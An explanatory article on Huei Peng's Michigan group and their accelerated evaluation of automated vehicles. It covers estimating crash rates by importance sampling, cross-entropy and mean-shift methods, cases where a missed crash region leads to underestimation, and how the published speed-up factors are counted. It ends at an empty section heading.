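# Huei Peng's accelerated evaluation of automated vehicles: estimating crash rates by importance sampling

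## Why road testing is slow, and what Peng's group proposed

Accelerated evaluation estimates how often an automated vehicle would crash in ordinary traffic, without driving it for the many millions of miles that a direct count takes. Huei Peng's group at the University of Michigan developed the method in the mid-2010s. The researchers fit a statistical model to recordings of human drivers, make dangerous moments more frequent in the model, simulate the vehicle in that altered traffic, and then adjust the result to estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic. Here, an automated vehicle is any vehicle in which a computer controls the speed, braking or steering. The group's main studies tested a fairly modest example, a simulated car with automatic distance-keeping or braking.

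Peng (1962–2022) was a professor of mechanical engineering who applied control theory to cars and trucks. From December 2015 to December 2021 he directed Mcity, Michigan's partnership with industry and government on automated and connected vehicles. Mcity has its own test track in Ann Arbor.

Ding Zhao did much of the detailed work as Peng's doctoral student, and his resulting dissertation, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Zhao, 2016), gives the fullest account. Henry Lam, from the department of industrial and operations engineering, contributed expertise in the statistics of rare events, on which he had already co-written a survey. David LeBlanc, of the university's Transportation Research Institute, knew the driving data and had worked on several of the field trials that recorded such data. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health paid for the study of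 lane changes, and one of its researchers, Christopher Pan, was a co-author. Zhao also thanks engineers at Ford and at the parts maker Denso.

### Waiting for a crash

Americans drove 2.99 trillion miles in 2013. Police reports for that year cover 5.7 million crashes, and 30,057 crashes were fatal. From these totals Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, worked out that a police-reported crash happens about once in 0.53 million miles and a fatal one about once in 99 million. The average licensed driver covers 14,012 miles a year, and so would wait 38 years for the first kind and, by the paper's figure, 6,877 years for the second. (Dividing 99 million by 14,012 gives nearer 7,100, but nothing hangs on the difference.)

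A tester who sees one crash in 530,000 miles has learned very little about the crash rate, because the next might come after 50,000 miles or after two million. To meet the standard of precision the group used in its simulations, the tester would need to see about forty crashes. At the human rate, that would take more than 20 million miles for police-reported crashes and around 4 billion for fatal ones. A safer vehicle would need even more miles because it crashes less often.

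RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation, made similar estimates in a 2016 study. One of them, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, was 11 billion miles, which would take 100 cars driving nonstop 518 years. Automotive Fleet's *New testing methods urged for self driving cars* quotes the study's co-author Nidhi Kalra as saying that developers "cannot drive their way to safety", and lists alternatives, including accelerated testing.

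In May 2017 the Michigan group made its case to the public in a white paper, *From the Lab to the Street* (Zhao and Peng 2017). It gives the same 11 billion miles as the distance needed to show, with 80% confidence, that a vehicle is 90% safer than human drivers, but does not derive the figure. In the RAND version the 80% is statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real improvement, which is different from confidence. The white paper's wording is therefore best read loosely, though the distance runs to billions of miles either way.

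A single test car running three shifts a day in city traffic needs about nine years to cover 2 million miles. (The 2017 printing mistakenly has 100 million, which Zhao and Peng corrected in a 2018 reprint.) Peng said in Mcity's *New way to test self-driving cars could cut 99.9% of validation costs* (2017) that even the largest road-testing efforts "fall woefully short of what is needed".

### The case against four older methods

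Shortcuts already existed, but Zhao and Peng objected that each gave up either realism or speed. They sorted existing practice into four approaches.

In a naturalistic field operational test, researchers fit instruments to a fleet of cars and ask ordinary people to drive them as they normally would. The recordings, known as naturalistic driving data, are realistic because they show real traffic and nobody chooses the scenarios. But such trials are slow, as the arithmetic above shows, and expensive. Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate that one costs at least $10 million. Google's driverless cars, which the company's own technicians and volunteers tested on public roads, had covered nearly 1.3 million miles by December 2015. Human drivers would be expected to have two or three police-reported crashes over that distance.

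Test miles also vary in how often they include difficult situations. *Mcity ABC Test* (Peng, 2019), a white paper proposing a track test that includes accelerated evaluation, cites a General Motors figure that situations such as left turns and lanes blocked by construction can be 40 times as frequent per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. A company that tests where driving is easy will accumulate miles quickly, and its safety drivers will rarely need to intervene. Peng thought that miles driven and human interventions, both popular measures, were too easy to manipulate.

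A fixed list of tests, or test matrix, avoids the waiting. Euro NCAP, the European body that rates new cars for safety, checks automatic emergency braking with three set-ups: a stationary car ahead, a slower car holding its speed, and a car that brakes. Such tests are quick and anyone can repeat them. But a manufacturer who knows the questions can tune the car to answer them. In a passage that Zhao quotes, Peng (2014), in *Evaluation of the Performance and Safety of Automated Vehicles*, with LeBlanc as co-author, likened a standard test to "an SAT exam for students with all problems pre-announced". (Zhao's bibliography dates the paper to 2012.)

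Crash tests are just as predictable, and Peng gives a good reason why this bothered no one. If structural damage and injuries simply get worse as impact speed rises, a test at one speed is a good guide to nearby speeds. Results for control software may not carry over in this way, because sensors, perception software and computing load interact. A car that brakes well in one test may do badly in another that looks almost the same. Peng therefore wanted the exact test conditions drawn at random within set limits, with every vehicle facing the same mix of difficulty.

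Another problem is that the designers of these lists mostly choose scenarios from crash databases, which record human failures. An automated vehicle may fail in ways that no human driver does. The issue has persisted beyond Peng's own work on it. Fortune (2024) reported that Henry Liu, by then the head of Michigan's testing centre, was calling for a national driver's test for self-driving vehicles. Whoever writes such a test has to decide how much of it to announce.

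Peng and others at Michigan had tried simulation as an alternative to road testing. Crude Monte Carlo simulation draws encounters at their natural frequency and counts how many end in a crash. One Michigan team generated 1.5 million forward-collision scenarios from recorded conflicts to assess warning and braking systems for heavy trucks. Computer time is much cheaper than a fleet, and the scenarios come from real driving. But crashes are still as rare as on the road, so nearly all the computer time goes to encounters in which nothing happens. When the simulation includes a real component or a human driver, it may save no time.

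Peng had worked on the remaining approach, worst-case search, himself. He and W.-H. Ma published a method for it in 1999, after Ma had used the idea to study rollover and jackknifing in articulated vehicles. They treated the problem as a game between two players, one supplying the control inputs and the other supplying disturbances to try to make the vehicle fail. Michigan researchers later treated the vehicle and its control system as a single unit and searched for the sequence of inputs, such as steering movements, that brought it closest to rolling over.

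Worst-case search is a good way to find weaknesses, but it gives no crash rate because it ranks manoeuvres by how much harm they do, regardless of how often anyone performs them. It could give the same score to a car that crashes only when the driver ahead does something that happens once in a billion encounters and a car that crashes in a situation that comes up every week. Zhao and Peng add that the worst case for one vehicle may be harmless to another, so a regulator cannot build a common test on it and an insurer cannot use it to set a fair premium. They still recommend the approach to manufacturers as a design tool, though even then it works best with a mathematical model of the vehicle, and companies guard their software closely.

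### The four steps

The group wanted the speed of a fixed test with an answer that still applied to the road. Zhao and Peng's analogy is corrosion testing. Car makers do not leave a car outside for ten years to see whether it rusts; they drive it through salt and mud troughs and calculate from the result how it would have aged. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, set out the equivalent for traffic in four steps:

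1. Model how human drivers around the automated vehicle behave, using naturalistic driving data. The resulting probabilities are the natural distribution.
2. Alter those probabilities so that risky behaviour becomes more common. This gives the accelerated distribution.
3. Run the automated vehicle through encounters drawn from the accelerated distribution, and record what happens.
4. Correct the results for the alteration, to recover the rates in ordinary traffic.

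(The dissertation and the white paper count six steps, because they list collecting the data and picking out the relevant events separately.)

The fourth step distinguishes this method from a test that is merely harder than normal driving. Suppose that a certain kind of dangerous lane change makes up one in 10,000 lane changes in real traffic but one in ten in the simulation. The simulation then shows it a thousand times too often, so each crash that follows from it counts as a thousandth of a crash. Statisticians call the general technique importance sampling, and had long used it for rare failures in finance, insurance and telecommunications. The Michigan researchers believed they were the first to use it to create safety tests for automated vehicles.

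Peng's group counted crashes, injuries, and conflicts. A conflict occurs when the automated vehicle comes within a set distance behind the other vehicle (about 30 feet), whether or not they touch. The group applied the method to cut-ins, in which another vehicle changes lanes into the space ahead of the automated vehicle, and to car-following, in which the automated vehicle drives behind a lead vehicle in the same lane. Car-following is harder to handle because the lead vehicle may speed up or brake at any time, so its motion has to be drawn at random again at every time step, while a cut-in needs only one random draw, at the moment of the lane change.

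The correction requires no knowledge of the automated vehicle's software, though choosing a good alteration may require some. In the car-following study, Zhao and colleagues used the equations of their simulated vehicle's controller to work out how the lead car should move to create dangerous situations.

Zhao assumes that the automated vehicle's sensors and controls work perfectly, that people treat it like any other car, and that only the first impact counts. The danger in these simulations therefore comes entirely from other drivers. However much the simulations are sped up, they cannot produce a crash that involves a perception error, such as the one in Arizona in March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. By Peng's account, the sensors detected her six seconds before impact, but the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as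 a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and decided to brake only 1.3 seconds before hitting her.

### The Safety Pilot recordings

The first step needs a great deal of recorded driving, and Michigan had an unusually good source in the Safety Pilot Model Deployment. This Ann Arbor programme tested connected vehicles, which exchange data with one another by radio. It involved 2,842 vehicles over more than two years, and they had logged 34.9 million miles by April 2015.

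The group's models of cut-ins and car-following use a much smaller part of this data. Only 98 sedans carried the data recorder and the forward-facing camera that measured the gap to the vehicle ahead, and the car-following model is based on about 1.3 million miles of driving. Mcity's 2017 announcement said the process drew on "more than 25 million miles of real-world driving", but that figure covers the programmes as a whole.

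Zhao and colleagues found 403,581 lane changes in the smaller set, whereas most earlier studies of lane changes had a few hundred. They logged each one when the other car's centre line crossed the lane marking, and kept those in which both cars were moving at 2 to 40 metres per second and the range, the distance from the front of the instrumented car to the rear of the one ahead, was under 75 metres. The camera's error was around 5% at 45 metres and 10% at 90. The researchers built their model only from the 173,692 lane changes in which the gap was closing. For each, they took the other car's speed, the range, and the time to collision, which is the range divided by the closing speed and gives the time until impact if neither car changes speed.

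For car-following, Peng's group looked for stretches where a car stayed less than 90 metres behind the same vehicle for more than 50 seconds, neither car changed lanes, and nobody cut in between them. They found 163,332, with measurements ten times a second.

The recordings cover 1.3 million miles, about as far as Google's cars had driven by the end of 2015. At the national average, drivers would have two or three police-reported crashes over that distance. The data include many ordinary lane changes but almost no disastrous ones, so the researchers have to estimate the probability of a really bad cut-in from the curve they fitted to all the other lane changes.

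## The mathematics of sampling danger and correcting for it

For now, we take the fitted model of human driving as given, including the extrapolated tail. It assigns a probability density f(x) to every encounter x. For a cut-in, x consists of the other car's speed, the inverse of the range and the inverse of the time to collision. Short ranges and short times to collision become large numbers when inverted, so the dangerous encounters lie in the upper tails of the distributions.

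The indicator I(x) equals 1 if simulating x results in a crash and 0 otherwise. The unknown γ is the probability that an encounter drawn from f ends in a crash, which is the average of I(x) over such encounters.

### Why counting crashes is slow

Crude Monte Carlo draws n encounters from f and divides the number of crashes by n. Each run independently ends in a crash with probability γ, so the variance of a single run is γ(1−γ) and the standard deviation of the estimate is √(γ(1−γ)/n). For large n the estimate is roughly normally distributed, and its confidence interval extends z standard deviations to each side, where z is 1.28 for 80% confidence.

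Zhao and colleagues measured precision by the relative half-width, which is half the width of the confidence interval divided by the estimate, and stopped once it fell below β = 0.2. That condition is

z √(γ(1−γ)/n) / γ ≤ β

and solving it for n gives

n ≥ (z²/β²) × (1−γ)/γ.

With the group's settings, z²/β² is about 41. When crashes are rare, 1−γ is very close to 1, so n is about 41/γ, or enough runs to see about 41 crashes. This is the source of the forty crashes in the road-testing arithmetic. Making the vehicle ten times safer makes the test ten times longer, and n grows without limit as γ approaches zero. The standard is also fairly loose. A test with 95% confidence and a half-width of 10% would need about 384 crashes.

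### The correction

Importance sampling draws encounters from a different density, f*, that produces more crashes. The crash probability is an integral, and multiplying and dividing inside it by f* changes nothing:

γ = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx = ∫ I(x) [f(x)/f*(x)] f*(x) dx.

The right-hand side is an average over draws from f*, and the bracket is the likelihood ratio, L(x) = f(x)/f*(x). The tester draws n encounters from f*, adds up L(x) for those that end in a crash, and divides by n. On average, this estimate is exactly γ for any f* that is positive wherever f is positive and a crash occurs. Weighting can't correct for a kind of crash that f allows and f* never produces, but f* can leave out harmless encounters without biasing the estimate.

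How many runs this takes depends on how much the weights vary. Let M be the average of I(x)L(x)² over draws from f*. The same steps as before give

n ≥ (z²/β²) × (M/γ² − 1).

If f* equals f, every weight is 1, M equals γ, and the formula reduces to the crude one. A good f* lowers M towards γ².

A one-variable example shows the size of the gain. Suppose danger X follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so f(x) = e⁻ˣ, and the vehicle crashes when X exceeds 12. The crash probability is then γ = e⁻¹², about 6.1 in a million, and crude sampling needs 41/γ, or about 6.7 million runs.

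Now draw X from an exponential distribution with mean 12 instead:

1. The new density is f*(x) = (1/12)e^(−x/12), and 37% of draws exceed 12.
2. The weight is L(x) = 12e^(−11x/12). At the crash threshold it is about 0.0002, and it shrinks from there.
3. Integrating f²/f* from 12 upwards gives M = (144/23)e⁻²³.
4. Dividing by γ² = e⁻²⁴ gives (144/23)e, or about 17.0.
5. The number of runs is therefore 41 × (17.0 − 1), or about 660.

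About 240 of the 660 runs end in a crash, and each of those crashes is weighted as at most 1/5,000 of a crash. Importance sampling reduces the amount of testing needed by a factor of about 10,000.

### The best possible distribution

In principle, one run is enough if f* is the natural distribution restricted to crashes, which equals f(x)/γ where the vehicle crashes and zero everywhere else. Every draw is then a crash with weight γ, so every run gives the exact crash rate. This f* is called the zero-variance distribution because the estimate never varies.

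Writing down the ideal distribution requires knowing γ, the number the test is meant to find, and exactly which encounters end in a crash. In the example both are known, and the ideal distribution is that of 12 plus an exponential variable with mean 1, but then there is no need to simulate. Even knowing approximately which encounters crash may not be enough. *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) notes that the ideal density can be so concentrated that it is hard to sample from, particularly when x has many dimensions.

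The zero-variance distribution is still useful as a target. Peng's group approached it in two ways, one for each driving scenario.

### Learning from crashes: the cross-entropy search

In early work on cut-ins, the researchers tuned f* by hand. They then automated the choice with the cross-entropy method, which Rubinstein had devised for rare-event problems. The method searches a family of distributions with an adjustable parameter for the member closest to the ideal, zero-variance distribution. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(ideal density/candidate density) over draws from the ideal distribution.

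The tester can choose the best candidate without knowing γ, because γ enters the ideal only as a constant factor and does not affect which candidate is best. The best candidate maximises the average of I(x) log(candidate density) under f, which the tester can estimate from crashes already simulated, weighting each by its likelihood ratio. In effect, the tester fits a curve to the crashes found so far, draws new encounters from that curve, and repeats.

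For an exponential family, the update sets the new mean to the weighted average of x over the crashes. In the worked example, the mean settles at 13 because values of X above 12 average 13. A mean of 13 also needs about 660 runs, so it is no better than the hand-picked 12.

The first round is harder, because 1,000 draws from the natural distribution would most likely contain no crash, leaving nothing to fit. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, dealt with this by loosening the definition of a crash. Early rounds counted any encounter in which the range or the time to collision fell below a generous threshold, and later rounds tightened it. In the worked example, a first round could count X above 4, which about 18 draws in 1,000 would satisfy. Fitting to those draws moves the mean to about 5, and 9% of draws from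 the new distribution exceed 12.

Zhao and colleagues ran the search separately for low, medium and high speeds. For conflicts, which depend on distance, the search shifted the range and left the time to collision close to its natural distribution. For crashes, it mainly shifted the time to collision, which also triggered the simulated car's emergency brake. The search used no information about how the brake worked. It needs only the crash outcomes and the two densities, so it can in principle be used on a vehicle whose software is secret.

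### Working out the likeliest crash: the mean shift

Car-following has too many random draws for a one-parameter family to work well. In Zhao and colleagues' model, the lead car's next acceleration is a constant, plus 0.85 times its current acceleration, minus a small multiple of its speed, plus a normally distributed random term. The model draws a new random term every 0.3 seconds, for up to 119 steps. A crash usually requires a series of these terms whose effects combine. Drawing each acceleration from a wide uniform distribution instead gave no usable crash rate after a million simulations.

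So they calculated the most likely sequence of pushes that causes a crash. Under a normal distribution, this is the sequence with the smallest sum of squared deviations from the ordinary mean. They minimised that sum while requiring the range to fall to zero by a chosen step and speeds, accelerations and forces to stay within physical limits. If the motion of both cars follows linear equations, the minimisation is a quadratic programme, which ordinary software solves quickly. The accelerated distribution keeps the natural spread of the pushes but moves their mean at each step to the calculated value.

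A crash could come at any step, so the researchers solved the problem for every feasible crash time and picked one of the solutions at random for each simulation. The denominator of the likelihood ratio therefore averages over all the crash times they could have picked. They shifted the mean without changing the spread because, for this kind of model, the number of runs needed then grows slowly as crashes become rarer.

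The drawback is that the linear equations must include the tested car's own controller, including how hard it reacts to an error in the gap. A company's driving software is unlikely to reduce to a five-by-five matrix. An approximate controller would not bias the corrected estimate, since the shifted normal distribution still covers every possible sequence of pushes, but it could direct the simulation toward the wrong crashes.

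### When the correct formula misleads

Importance sampling can be dangerous when it targets the wrong crashes. Suppose that danger X has a standard normal distribution, and that the vehicle crashes when X is above 4 and also, because of a fault nobody suspects, when X is below −3. A tester who knows only about the crashes above 4 would naturally draw from a normal distribution centred on 4.

The true crash probability is about 1.4 in a thousand, nearly all of it from the fault. The altered distribution covers the region below −3, so the identity holds and the estimate is correct on average. But a draw lands there only about once in 800 billion runs, and each such draw carries a weight of at least 485 million. Any realistic test will miss the fault, record only the familiar crashes, and give an estimate of about 3.2 in 100,000, which is 44 times too low.

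The tester cannot detect the missing crashes from the error bar. By the formula above, this test needs about 160 trillion runs. But M is an average that the tester has to estimate from the same simulations, so the estimate also leaves out the missing crashes. The relative half-width calculated from the observed runs falls below 0.2 after about 190 runs, and the test stops.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this result in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. Their co-authors include Lam and Zhao, who helped to build the original method. The paper describes the crash region through its dominating points, each the most likely crash in its neighbourhood. Sampling from a mixture of normal distributions centred on all of these points is efficient. If the mixture leaves one out, the true relative error can be arbitrarily large even when the relative error computed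 from the sample looks acceptable.

They also demonstrated the problem with the cross-entropy method, using a two-dimensional example with two dominating points. A search restricted to a single normal distribution found only one of them. Its estimates were about 50% too low, yet the estimated relative error was under 5% for most of the range tested. Allowing the search to use two normal distributions fixed the problem, but a tester would have to know that two were needed.

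Missing a region is not always serious. If the hidden fault were at −6 instead of −3, overlooking it would lower the estimate by only 0.003%, although the variance formula would still give a required number of runs in the quadrillions. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overconservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that such variance-based criteria are too strict. But a tester who has not found a region cannot say how much probability it holds.

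The original cut-in study has a milder form of the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues fitted a Pareto distribution to inverse range but sampled from an exponential because it gives the cross-entropy update a closed form. The Pareto tail falls as a power of x, while the exponential tail falls much faster. If x had no upper limit, the weights in the tail would grow so fast that M could be infinite, and the usual error bar would be invalid.

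They avoided this by truncating the distribution to ranges between 0.1 and 75 metres. The weights then have a maximum, M is finite, and the error bar is valid if the test runs long enough. But truncation doesn't keep that maximum small. For example, with an exponential of mean 0.05 per metre and a Pareto tail that falls as 1/x³ (illustrative values, not the fitted ones), the weight grows nearly 3,000-fold as the gap shrinks from two metres to one. It grows another 60 million-fold as the gap shrinks from one metre to half a metre.

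The search for conflicts widened the exponential considerably, which helps, and the conflict rate converged to the crude estimate. For crashes, the search kept the exponential for inverse range close to the one that best matched the Pareto overall, so its tail stayed thin. The effect of this depends on how many crashes begin with a gap of about a metre.

Huang and colleagues later split each variable into intervals with a separate curve for each. This could lose coverage in a new way, because if one round found no crashes in an interval, the update gave that interval zero probability and later rounds could never sample it. To prevent this, they suggested a floor of, for example, 1% of the draws.

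### Bounds with a guarantee

Arief and colleagues' remedy, Deep-PrAE, estimates a number that is very unlikely to be below the crash probability, rather than the probability itself. It first collects simulated encounters by any means available, including a poor cross-entropy search, and labels each as a crash or safe. It then assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if an encounter causes a crash, so does any encounter at least as extreme in every variable. It follows that if an encounter is safe, so is any encounter that is no more extreme in any variable. Every possible crash must therefore lie outside the boxes that stretch from the origin to each safe sample.

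A neural network learns a smoother version of this boundary, and the method adjusts the network's threshold until the region classified as safe fits entirely inside the boxes. The remaining region contains all the crashes and probably some safe encounters. An optimisation routine finds all of that region's dominating points, and importance sampling estimates the region's probability. This last stage needs no further vehicle simulation, because the network determines which samples fall in the region.

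The method guarantees that its result falls below the true crash probability by more than a chosen fraction only with a chosen small probability, and that the number of runs grows slowly as crashes become rarer. The bound still holds if the network is badly trained, but it is looser. In the two-dimensional test, the bounds held even though the first-stage samples came from the single-normal search that had gone wrong.

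The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, which the cut-in model does not have; Arief and colleagues left the extension to other light-tailed distributions for later work. The monotonicity assumption is a bigger worry, because an emergency brake that acts only below a certain time to collision could save the car from a severe cut-in but react too late to a slightly milder one. Arief and colleagues call their own car-following example only close to monotone, so strictly speaking the guarantee does not cover it. No such bound can correct for a natural distribution that misrepresents real traffic.

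*Black-Box Rare-Event Simulation for Safety Testing of AI Agents* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a survey by four of the Deep-PrAE researchers, including Lam and Zhao. It focuses on the same problem, underestimation, and compares ways of building confidence intervals for crude Monte Carlo that reduce it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same failure in language models, where a sampler can produce harmful outputs more often and still miss the kinds that matter most.

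Some newer methods add guarantees. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) limits the shape of each normal distribution in the mixture so that the search cannot collapse onto a small part of the crash region. This guarantees a finite variance, as truncation did in the cut-in study, but the variance can still be very large. *SCARCE* (2026) approaches the rare event through a series of progressively rarer events, and a tester who stops early can still report a valid one-sided bound.

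*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adapts a Bernstein inequality, which bounds the error for a finite number of runs, to weighted samples. Such inequalities normally require a known upper limit on the weights. For the vehicle with the hidden fault, that limit would be at least 485 million, which would make the bound too wide to use, though the tester would at least know that 190 runs were not enough.

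## Simulation studies and what their speed-up figures count

Peng's group published speed-up factors from about 300 to more than 100,000, but the figures measure different things. Some compare miles, others compare simulated encounters, and one of the earliest compares a simulation with national crash statistics.

### An early version without a correction

In the second chapter of his dissertation, Zhao made traffic riskier but could not convert the result back to ordinary driving. He simulated three cars in one lane, with the automated vehicle between two human drivers. He based the lead driver's behaviour on an earlier Michigan field trial, in which 108 people drove instrumented cars for 213,000 miles. For each 1 mph speed band, Zhao fitted a mixture of four normal distributions to pairs of accelerations recorded 0.3 seconds apart. For the rear driver, he used a model that Peng and a colleague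 had built to reproduce human mistakes. This simulated driver misjudges closing speed, reacts late and sometimes looks away from the road.

Lead drivers hold a steady speed most of the time. Zhao removed 99.5% of this behaviour, so the lead car accelerated and braked harder and more often. He tested two automated vehicles in this traffic. Both used the same adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set time gap to the car ahead, but their automatic emergency brakes differed, one modelled on a Volvo's and the other on an Infiniti's. Each simulation ran until the estimated error fell below 10% at 97% confidence.

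The car with the more aggressive emergency brake went farther between collisions with the lead car. Both cars were hit from behind about equally often, mostly because the driver behind was not paying attention. The brake was active in only 2.5% of these rear impacts for one design and 4% for the other.

To estimate the speed-up, Zhao replaced the automated vehicle with the human-driver model and found one crash per 6.98 miles. American drivers had one police-reported rear-end crash per 817,000 miles in 2013. Zhao halved that distance to allow for unreported crashes, divided it by 6.98, and got a speed-up of about 58,500 times.

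If the simulated drivers are clumsier than real ones, that calculation counts the difference as acceleration, so it does not isolate the effect of the riskier traffic. Without likelihood ratios, a crash rate from this traffic has no known relation to the rate on the road, so Zhao offered the result only as a relative score for comparing vehicles. Even the ranking could be wrong if one car handles violent braking better and the other handles the far more common mild braking better.

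### Cut-ins

Importance sampling supplied the missing correction. In the cut-in study, Zhao and colleagues drew the speed of the car cutting in from recorded speeds, the inverse range from a Pareto distribution, and the inverse time to collision from an exponential distribution whose mean falls as that speed rises. The car then held its speed, so the outcome depended on whether the automated vehicle slowed in time.

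The simulated vehicle had a cruise control designed to keep a two-second gap and an emergency brake modelled on that of a 2011 Volvo V60. The brake model was based on track tests by the German motoring club ADAC, owner's manuals, Euro NCAP material and videos. When the time to collision fell below a threshold that depended on speed, the brake built up to a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared. Zhao and colleagues warn that the brake model is an approximation and may not represent the production system well.

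The researchers ran both accelerated and crude simulations until the estimates met their group's usual standard of precision. For each crash, they calculated the probability of a moderate-to-fatal injury from the difference in speed at impact, using a published curve that reaches 50% at about 67 kilometres per hour. The injury rate was an average of these probabilities, not a count of injured people.

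The published speed-up factors compare miles:

- For conflicts, 45,300 miles of ordinary driving against 16.4 accelerated miles, a factor of 2,770.
- For crashes, 47.1 million miles against 4,020, a factor of 11,700.
- For injuries, 47.0 million miles against 2,530, a factor of 18,600.

The crash estimate took 6.13 million runs with crude simulation, 114,000 with the distribution Zhao had first tuned by hand, and 57,700 with the one found by cross-entropy search.

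Zhao then tried the hand-tuned distribution on conflicts. It produced many of them, but their weights were so uneven that the estimate had not converged after 100,000 runs, while crude simulation needed only 5,900. An accelerated distribution that works well for crashes can therefore be much worse than crude simulation for a milder event, even with the same car and traffic.

### Car-following

In the car-following study, both cars started at 20 metres per second, two seconds apart. The simulated vehicle used a single linear controller for both everyday driving and emergencies, with no separate emergency brake. The controller adjusted the driving or braking force according to the error in the gap and the closing speed.

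The baseline that had given Zhao and colleagues no usable crash rate drew each of the lead car's accelerations from a uniform distribution six standard deviations wide, centred on the ordinary prediction. Because the draws were independent, hard acceleration or braking was soon cancelled by its opposite, so the lead car jittered but was not hard to follow.

The calculated mean shift produced sustained manoeuvres instead. In a typical crash, the lead car speeds up and opens a gap, the automated vehicle accelerates to close it, and the lead car brakes hard just as the automated vehicle overshoots. Zhao and colleagues noted that neither the Euro NCAP protocols of the time nor the ISO standard tests included this sequence, and suggested that certification tests might adopt some of the manoeuvres their method found.

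Crude simulation needed 430 million runs to estimate the crash rate, while the accelerated version needed 3,840, a reduction by a factor of 112,000. For injuries, the number of runs fell from 420 million to 3,100, a factor of 135,000. For conflicts, it fell from 1.07 million to 3,260, a far smaller factor of about 330.

The study used the same stopping thresholds as the cut-in study, but its printed formula for the half-width uses the standard deviation of the successive running estimates, which is not the standard error of the final estimate. This may only be a notation error. If the program followed the formula, neither set of runs stopped at quite the stated precision.

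### Fitting the curve in pieces

The cut-in model had a weakness in the tail, which contains the few dangerous lane changes that matter most. Because one curve had to fit every recorded lane change, the thousands of ordinary ones largely determined its shape, and the dangerous ones had little influence. Huang, Zhao and colleagues introduced their piecewise curves in *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in the Frontal Cut-in Scenario* (2016) to fit the tail separately. Peng co-wrote this conference version but not the longer 2017 paper that followed.

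They used three exponential pieces for the inverse range. For the inverse time to collision, they combined two normal distributions for ordinary lane changes with an exponential tail. The simulated vehicle again had adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking, and the stopping rule was unchanged.

Averaged over ten repetitions, the piecewise accelerated distribution needed 7,840 runs to estimate the crash rate, 36% fewer than the 12,320 needed with a single exponential. A single comparison had given 7,800 against 13,800, or 44% fewer, which shows how much these counts vary by chance. Most of the group's other run counts appear to come from one simulation each, so their second and third digits are unreliable.

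Huang and colleagues calculated the number of crude simulation runs needed instead of carrying them out. They put their estimated crash probability, 7.4 in ten million, into the standard formula and obtained 55 million runs. Dividing by 7,840 gives the 7,000-fold speed-up they claim.

### Miles, encounters and the cost of the search

Counting simulated encounters makes the importance-sampling studies easier to compare.

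| Study and event | Crude runs | Accelerated runs | Factor in runs | Published factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in, conflicts | 5,900 | 364 | 16 | 2,770 (miles) |
| Cut-in, crashes | 6.13 million | 57,700 | 106 | 11,700 (miles) |
| Cut-in, injuries | 6.12 million | 36,300 | 169 | 18,600 (miles) |
| Car-following, conflicts | 1.07 million | 3,260 | 328 | 328 (runs) |
| Car-following, crashes | 430 million | 3,840 | 112,000 | 112,000 (runs) |
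| Car-following, injuries | 420 million | 3,100 | 135,000 | 135,000 (runs) |
| Piecewise cut-in, crashes | 55 million (calculated) | 7,840 | 7,000 | 7,000 (runs) |

The large difference between the two factors for cut-ins comes from the driving between lane changes. In the Michigan recordings, a car encountered a cut-in with a closing gap once every 7.64 miles. For each encounter, Zhao and colleagues counted all 7.64 miles for ordinary driving, but only the distance covered during the encounter for the accelerated test. That distance averages about 70 metres in the conflict simulations and 110 metres in the crash simulations. Leaving out the miles between encounters accounts for a factor of about 170 for conflicts and 110 for crashes.

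This is a real saving compared with road testing, and Zhao and colleagues say that their factors combine it with the gain from importance sampling. But any test that starts at the cut-in gets the same saving, including crude simulation and a track test in which a second car cuts in repeatedly. The gain from importance sampling alone is the reduction in the number of runs, by a factor of 16 for conflicts and 106 for crashes.

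Even that leaves out the runs needed to find a good accelerated distribution. For conflicts, the cross-entropy search used ten rounds of 100 lane changes, or about 1,000 runs, to prepare a test of 364. Counting the search runs reduces the 16-fold gain to about fourfold. If each of the three speed ranges had its own 100 runs per round, the gain falls below twofold.

In the 2017 paper, Huang and colleagues list the search runs (24,000 for the piecewise method and 30,000 for the single distribution) but leave them out of the headline speed-up. Including them raises the piecewise total to 31,840 runs and lowers the speed-up to about 1,700-fold. The piecewise method's advantage over the single distribution also shrinks, from 36% fewer runs to 25% fewer.

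How much the search runs matter depends on what the tester does next. Halving the error bar takes four times as many final runs but no new search, so the search becomes a smaller part of the total. A tester could also start from an old search when a software update has changed the car only slightly. The car-following method needs almost no search runs, because it finds the mean shifts by solving equations.

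### Why rarer events give larger factors

In the car-following simulations, the accelerated test took 3,260 runs for conflicts and 3,840 for crashes. Crude simulation took 400 times as many runs for crashes as for conflicts, because crashes are rarer. This accounts for nearly all of the difference between the 330-fold speed-up for conflicts and the 112,000-fold speed-up for crashes.

Importance sampling makes rare events more frequent, so only crude simulation has to run until they occur by chance. The same method would therefore give a larger speed-up factor for a safer car, so a factor measured on one simulated car is a poor guide to the speed-up for another.

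Zhao and colleagues also attributed the higher injury factors to rarity, but the run counts do not support this. In both scenarios, crude simulation needed about as many runs for injuries as for crashes. Every simulated crash adds some probability of injury to the average, so there is no need to wait for a rare injury. The extra gain came from accelerated simulation, which for cut-ins needed 36,300 runs for injuries and 57,700 for crashes. This is probably because severe crashes have small weights and high injury probabilities, and multiplying the two makes the contributions more even.

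### What agreement between the simulations can test

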